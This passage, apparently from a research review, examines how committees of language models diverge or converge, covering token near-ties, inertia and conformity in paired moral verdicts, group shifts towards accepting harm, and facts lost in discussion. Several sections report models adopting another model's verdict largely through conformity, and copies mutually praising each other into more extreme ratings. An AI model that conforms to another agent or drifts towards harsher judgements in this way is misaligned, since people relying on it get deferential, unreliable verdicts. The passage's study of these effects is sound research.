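| Size of nudge, relative to the hidden state | Branches at near-ties | Branches at clear-cut positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
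| 0.1% to 10% | 142 of 3,200 (4.4%) | 0 of 1,600 |
| 30% | 128 of 640 (20%) | 0 of 320 |
| 100% | 334 of 640 (52%) | 0 of 320 |

More than half of the branches therefore came from a nudge as large as the hidden state. The 11.8% depends on which nudges the researchers chose and does not measure how often committees branch in ordinary use, as Shimao and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge. The difference between near-ties and clear-cut positions is more informative, and it also appeared in five other policy cases (14.9% against 0.2%) and in a smaller Qwen model (17.2% against none).

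When Shimao and Khern-am-nuai restricted the test to words and numbers, excluding punctuation, near-ties still branched in 10.8% of trials and clear-cut positions again in none. As expected, nudges designed to narrow the gap between the two leading tokens caused a branch more often (43.3% of trials) than nudges designed to widen it (2.5%).

Rounding errors also change the output when the leading scores are nearly tied, and *MarginGate* (2026) uses this to make output fully repeatable. It rechecks only the steps where those scores are close, which were 18.6% of the total for one Llama model and 15.1% for a Qwen model. This would take less computation than rechecking every step, but it wouldn't help when someone rewords the case.

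Even rare changes add up over a long discussion. In the small model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, batching changed the leading token about once in every 526 steps. At that rate, a five-agent committee writing 100-token messages would have an 85% chance of at least one change in the first two rounds. Near-ties may be even more common in newer systems, since Yuan and colleagues found that the two leading tokens are often very close in probability in reasoning models.

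### From a changed word to a changed decision

Most changed words probably don't affect the outcome. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai took 15 branches that had occurred at near-ties and let the committee continue each one to round 20. The later text differed in all 15, but a preference or the decision changed in four, and the final recommendation in three. When they continued 16 discussions without a nudge, every later message and the final result stayed the same.

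So a single altered token can change a committee's recommendation, but how often it does is much less certain. Three out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%. The researchers also chose which branches to follow, and all 15 came from one case and one small model.

A synonym may change what one committee member writes when two options are nearly tied. The changed sentence then enters the shared record, where another member builds on it, and the committee may end up with a different recommendation. This sequence is plausible, but it has not been fully established for the original experiment. Rewording also changes many hidden states at once, including some that affect clear-cut choices, so near-ties may not explain every difference between wordings.

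### Does the discussion do the amplifying?

A tiny change can also make a single model's output diverge when it writes at length. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made very small random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and tracked the model's text and hidden states. Nearby runs moved apart in sudden jumps but stayed within bounds. Near-ties would produce this pattern, because a disturbance has no visible effect until it changes a token, after which the model continues a different text.

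The committee results could therefore be an effect of long texts in general. The follow-up has no matching condition in which one model continues alone from the same branch, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai say they can't isolate any extra amplification by the committee. Such a control would resemble the condition in debate experiments where copies revise alone. One model would start from the same altered sentence, write as much text as the five members did, and then make a recommendation. If its recommendation changed as often as the committee's, the exchange between members would not be the cause.

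Some discussions should even shrink differences. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three copies diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms over five rounds of revision, with each copy reading one neighbour's answer. They describe a copy's opinion x by

new x = x − α(x − neighbour's x) − β(x − anchor)

where the anchor is a hidden belief that keeps pulling the copy back, α is the pull of the neighbour, and β is the pull of the anchor. Suppose that two runs have the same anchors but start from different opinions. The pull between neighbours cancels out in the group average, so each round multiplies the average difference between the runs by 1 − β. Pokharel and Dantu estimate β at about 0.34 to 0.36 for the three models they tested. At 0.34, five rounds would leave 0.66⁵, or one-eighth, of the original difference.

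The evidence for these anchors varies by model. When fitted to two runs and used to predict the third, the formula explained 44% of the variation in the changes for Llama 3.1 70B but only 8% for Qwen3-32B. For gpt-oss-20B, it did worse than a constant guess. A simpler rule in which copies move towards their neighbours worked better for gpt-oss-20B, but that rule doesn't enlarge differences either. Llama's probability for the right diagnosis also varied the most within a run, over a range of 0.26 on average, compared with 0.09 for Qwen and 0.12 for gpt-oss.

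Both sets of results may hold for their own tasks. Symptoms often point towards one disease, so each copy returns to much the same belief. The policy options were meant to be about equally attractive, so a small influence could decide which one a committee settles on. A rewording might also move the anchor, the belief each copy is pulled back to, and the difference would then last however strong the pull was. Running the diagnosis groups and the policy committees with the same models and the same number of rounds would help show whether the type of question explains the different results.

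### Different names at the start

Groups can also diverge because their members have different names. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to each other with no set topic or task. They measured how much separate conversations differed in meaning, with 0 meaning no difference. At temperature 0, the average difference was still 0.45 for Phi-4 and 0.27 for GPT-4-mini, larger than at some higher temperatures.

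Kong and colleagues point out that each run gave the members new names and identifiers. Two runs therefore started differently even at temperature 0, and the members' responses can preserve or enlarge the effect. The names may not be the only cause of differences between runs, because the members also spoke in a random order in each round and commercial models add rounding noise. Fixing the names and the speaking order separately would show how much each contributes.

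The study mainly found that the conversations stayed within a narrow range of meanings, even though the members kept using new words. In runs of 1,000 rounds, the text's distance from its starting point grew at first and then levelled off. The last 500 rounds differed from the first ten by only 0.19 on average. The distance levelled off in a similar way when a single model kept responding to itself, so this effect doesn't require a group either.

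Conversations can each settle down and still remain different from one another, as with the copies that imitate one another until they agree. When Kong and colleagues grouped stretches of text by meaning, a stretch's group depended more on which run it came from than on whether it came early or late. Removing memory from GPT-4-mini's conversations made separate runs more alike, which fits the committee results, but it also reduced how far each conversation moved from its starting point.

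## Moral and political questions discussed by groups of models

Identical reruns of the policy committees often ended in different recommendations, so their discussions made the outcomes vary. Discussion could also shift every group in the same direction, for example towards more lenient verdicts. Researchers can't use accuracy to distinguish these two effects when no answer is correct, so they have to look at which models change their answers, how often and in which direction.

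Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used Reddit quarrels in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, as they did in their later work with single models. They chose the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. Pairs of models drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged these quarrels at temperature 1. In the simultaneous format, each model first gave a verdict and a short explanation without seeing the other's. If the verdicts matched, the discussion ended. Otherwise, each model read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds.

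| Pair | Disagreed at first | Revised a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 33.9% | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 46.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The revision rates are percentages of all 1,000 dilemmas, including those where the two models agreed from the start and had no reason to revise. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed, Gemini revised its verdict 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 1%.

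Discussion therefore tended to move this pair's verdicts towards clearing the narrator. GPT-4.1 initially blamed only the other person in 84.9% of the dilemmas, compared with 50.9% for Gemini. Since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict only six times, almost every verdict the pair agreed on was the one GPT-4.1 had started with, and most of those cleared the narrator. A model that changed its verdicts as rarely but judged narrators more harshly would presumably have moved Gemini's verdicts in the opposite direction.

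Some of this apparent persuasion may be chance. GPT-4.1 and Gemini eventually agreed on 290 of the 464 dilemmas on which they first disagreed, or 63%. But a discussion stops as soon as the verdicts match. If Gemini had answered afresh each round, regardless of GPT-4.1's answers, with a 28% chance of matching its verdict each time, three more rounds would also have produced agreement in 63% of cases.

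Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, but each model judged every dilemma alone in the first round of two different pairings, which is close to a repeat. Claude blamed only the other person in 55.6% of dilemmas in one pairing and 55.4% in the other, and Gemini in 51.9% and 50.9%. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 78.8% and 84.9%, a gap of more than three standard errors. The published prompt differs between pairings only in the name it gives the model, such as Agent 1. If the researchers numbered the models in the order they list the pairs, only GPT-4.1's number changed. Comparing these first-round verdicts dilemma by dilemma would give an estimate, without new runs, of how often a model's verdict changes when the wording stays the same, at least for Claude and Gemini.

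### Who speaks first

In the sequential format, the second model reads the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of dilemmas, compared with 66% in the simultaneous format. GPT-4.1 rarely changed a verdict it had already given, but it readily adopted Claude's if it had not yet given one. Gemini also agreed about 90% of the time when it answered second.

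When GPT-4.1 answered first and Claude second, they agreed about 40% of the time in the first round, compared with 66% when neither saw the other's verdict. Reading GPT-4.1's answer therefore affected Claude's verdicts. Claude may have looked for something to dispute, but the study doesn't test this.

Speaking order also affected groups of all three models, which nearly always reached agreement. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the final verdicts blamed only the other person. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

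To separate a model's tendency to stick to its verdict (inertia) from its tendency to follow others (conformity), Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one formula to all the discussions. Each possible verdict v gets a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α × [1 if the model's last verdict was v] + γ₁ × (earlier-round verdicts for v) + γ₂ × (verdicts for v so far this round)

Here θ is the model's general liking for that verdict and φ is how strongly the dilemma itself suggests it. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The table converts α, γ₁ and γ₂ into the factors by which they multiply the odds of a verdict:

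| Model | Gave it last round (α) | Each earlier-round verdict (γ₁) | Each verdict this round (γ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

Suppose a dilemma favours two verdicts equally, and a model chose one last round but another model has just chosen the other. Ignoring the small effect of earlier rounds, GPT-4.1 would switch with probability 8.68/(8.68 + 8.27), or 51%, compared with 65% for Gemini and 19% for Claude. GPT-4.1 can thus be both the most stubborn and the most conformist of the three, depending on when it receives the other model's verdict.

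The inertia figures probably combine stubbornness with each model's own view of particular dilemmas, because the formula has no separate term for that view. If GPT-4.1 would always find a narrator blameless, for reasons the other models don't share, the formula counts its consistency as inertia. Hiding a model's previous verdict from it would separate the two effects. Gemini's factor of 1.01 for earlier rounds suggests that it often changed its verdict without being drawn to its partner's, which also fits the idea that some of its agreement with GPT-4.1 was due to chance.

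Inertia also depends on the instructions. The standard prompt made the correct verdict the top priority and warned against switching just to agree. When the researchers gave more weight to consensus, GPT-4.1's revision rate rose fivefold when paired with Claude and eighteenfold with Gemini. Final agreement rose much less, from 90.6% to 93.8% with Claude and from 82.6% to 92.7% with Gemini. Sometimes each model adopted the other's verdict in the same round, so they still disagreed.

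### Harming one person to help several

Discussion can shift the judgements of a group even when all its members are copies of one model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave GPT-4.1 and five open models moral dilemmas in which harming someone would benefit more people. Utilitarians judge such acts by their total consequences. A model working alone wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies discussed the case for six rounds, aiming for consensus, and then each rated the act privately.

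All six models became more accepting of direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Overall, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were 1.8 times as high in groups. For example, if a lone model had a 30% chance of giving a rating of 4 or more, a group member's chance would be 44%. The factor ranged from 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was significant only in groups of three, to 5.2 for Gemma 3. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person, didn't change significantly.

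A group that gave direct harm a higher rating may have found it less wrong without approving of it. Models working alone gave it average ratings between 2.66 (GPT-4.1) and 3.56 (QwQ), below the neutral point of 4. Groups also didn't always become more accepting. In a separate set of dilemmas about taking harmful action, groups of QwQ and Qwen3 did, but groups of Qwen2.5 became less accepting.

Groups of people also make more utilitarian judgements than individuals. Keshmirian and colleagues summarise research that attributes this to groups giving more weight to consequences, not to their caring less about moral rules. They conclude that the mechanism is different in models and varies between them. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large. Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which looks more like general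 leniency than utilitarianism.

The evidence about these mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. When the researchers pooled the models, acceptance rose significantly in only one of four types of scenario, the one in which acting both led to the best outcome and respected the moral rule. More weight on consequences would have this effect, but so would more weight on rules or a greater readiness to act. The paper also reports that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but its table of results for individual models seems to show that five of the six became less impartial and more willing to inflict harm.

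### Ending up outside the starting range

In one discussion printed by Keshmirian and colleagues, two copies of a model considered a wartime parent who must hand over one of two children to be killed or lose both. The copies first rated handing over one child 2 and 3. Each then praised the other's reasoning and raised its own rating until both reached 6, and one went up to 7 in private. Both ended with a more extreme opinion than either had at the start, which could not happen if members of a group only moved towards one another.

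Pokharel and Dantu found something similar in their diagnosis groups, where there is a right answer. In one run, copies of Llama raised the probability they assigned to the correct disease from 0.60 to 0.93. The probability rose more than 0.10 above every copy's initial figure in 77% of Llama's runs, 23% of Qwen's and 27% of gpt-oss's. Llama's groups were still less accurate, favouring the correct disease at the end of 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

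Noise should produce small excursions like these. At a margin of only 0.02, all three models left the starting range in about 75% of runs. Each run has three initial probabilities and 15 later ones, so if all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be a later one 83% of the time. Llama's larger excursions are harder to attribute to noise, because the hidden-anchor formula partly predicted its movements in new runs.

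A copy could also leave the range without a group. Under the formula's assumption that a hidden belief keeps pulling a copy back, a copy that revised its answer alone would move towards that belief. Neither study included copies that revised alone for the same number of rounds.

### Facts that disappear

A group can also converge because its members stop mentioning whatever divided them. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this by breaking 710 Reddit quarrels and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements. GPT-5 marked the facts that could affect the answer to a yes/no question about each case. The researchers gave four copies of a model different selections of the facts, assigned each copy a yes or no answer to defend, and let them discuss the question for three rounds.

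By the end of the discussion, between 22% and 72% of the important facts no longer appeared in any member's message, depending on the model, the topic and which members could read each other's messages. GPT-4.1 lost the most. When all its copies could read each other's messages about the news stories, 67.8% of the important facts disappeared, compared with 19.2% when each copy rewrote its view alone for three rounds, so most of the loss came from the discussion.

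Members saw only the latest messages, not the whole discussion, so any fact those messages left out was lost. Each member also had to fit its view into a single paragraph, which probably made them leave out more. A committee that kept a permanent list of facts, or reread the case in every round, might lose far fewer facts.

GPT-5 judged that the facts still in circulation after three rounds would give a misleading picture in 64.5% of the Reddit cases and 58.4% of the news stories. Wan and colleagues also tested the groups on clear-cut quarrels that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, and the groups got 19.2% of these wrong. Some of those errors may be random, since a model that judges a case correctly once won't always do so again.

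Opinions also converged, but the researchers had assigned the opening positions and then allowed the models to change them. In 59% to 76% of cases, the group's final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, so many members may have dropped an assigned role instead of being persuaded. Telling the copies to be stubborn kept their opinions apart but did little to preserve the facts, so the loss of differing opinions and the loss of facts can occur separately.

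### Disagreeing without switching sides

When models choose their own starting positions, they may argue at length but barely change them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three members debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether Ukraine should join NATO and whether homosexuality is morally acceptable. The committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three GPT-5.6 models, or Terra and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

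Every turn came with a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to look for weaknesses, or no instruction about tone. Members replied to the previous message, said how far they agreed with it, and gave their current answer to the survey question. For committees of two, the results were as follows (the last column combines the published figures for individual members):

| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly | No tone set | Hostile | Final answer differed from first |
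|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| One model family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 7.8% |
| Different families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 5.5% |

In committees of both sizes, members reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. The friendly instructions made little difference because the models were already agreeable without them. Between 92.2% and 96.6% of final answers matched the initial ones. Because each debate mixed tones, these figures don't show whether a wholly hostile debate would change more answers.

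A model can agree with a message without agreeing with its conclusion. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed from the start that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under hostile instructions, they argued about whether university is a fundamental right and whether it suits everyone. Inkling conceded a point, but the argument gave neither model a reason to change its answer.

To create real opposition, Qian privately told one member to argue against the conclusion it had just read. The share of replies to these challenges that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. But the members who received them changed their answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the same answer can be reasonable. If both members of a committee answer that education matters equally for girls, a forced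 argument to the contrary should not change either answer.

### Why the revision rates differ

The gap between revision rates of 41% and 5% may partly reflect how often the models disagreed to begin with. The Reddit study selected disputes that divided people, and the models disagreed at first on a third to a half of them. Qian doesn't report how often members started with different answers, but the high rates of strong agreement suggest that many debates began with little disagreement. The published figures imply that, after a message that leaned towards disagreement, members changed their answer about 20% of the time in committees from one family or one model, and 11% of the time in mixed ones. These rates are well above the overall rates but far below Gemini's 89%.

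The choice of models accounts for some of the remaining gap. All of Qian's models reasoned before replying, and in *Jagged Judges* the models that did so changed their verdicts least often when challenged. Resistance isn't unique to newer models, though, since GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in only 1% to 9% of its disagreements. The instructions also differed, and GPT-4.1's response to a changed prompt shows how much they can matter. Qian's prompt told members not to change their position merely because they had to report it, while the utilitarian study asked for consensus.

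Each study also counts a different kind of change. If a moral rating rises from 2 to 3, the utilitarian study records a shift, but a count of final answers would record "unacceptable" both times. Qian also found these smaller changes. When Qwen received a message that leaned towards disagreement and disagreed in return, its endorsement of its own earlier statement averaged 5.81 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.74 after neutral filler of the same length. Inkling's endorsement hardly changed. Discussion can therefore weaken a model's support for its reasons without changing its choice.

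### What the missing baselines leave open

All these results would be easier to interpret if they were compared with a reflection control, as in the debate experiments, and with a repeat of the whole discussion from the beginning.

| Study | Solitary baseline | Repeated discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | First-round verdicts only | No |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | One answer alone | Three per case |
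| Pokharel and Dantu | No | Three per case |
| Wan and colleagues | Three rounds alone, for lost facts | Not reported |
| Qian | Filler messages, for endorsement only | No identical repeats |

The Reddit study didn't test a model that reconsiders alone, so it is unclear how many of Claude's and Gemini's revisions came from the other model's arguments. The utilitarian study compares a single answer with one that follows six rounds of text, so more thinking, rather than discussion, could have produced the shift. Wan and colleagues can attribute most of GPT-4.1's lost facts to interaction, but they report no comparison that would let them do the same for the convergence of opinions.

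The lack of repeats matters most where answers seem stable. Qian measured the probability that Qwen assigned to its chosen answer, with reasoning switched off for the measurement. It averaged 45.9% when the prompt contained only the question and 93.0% once the conversation included Qwen's own answer. In the two-member debates, Qwen's final answer differed from its first only 7.0% of the time. But if Qwen's first answers with reasoning switched on vary anywhere near as much as the 45.9% figure suggests, a new debate on the same question would often start from a different answer, which Qwen would then change just as rarely.
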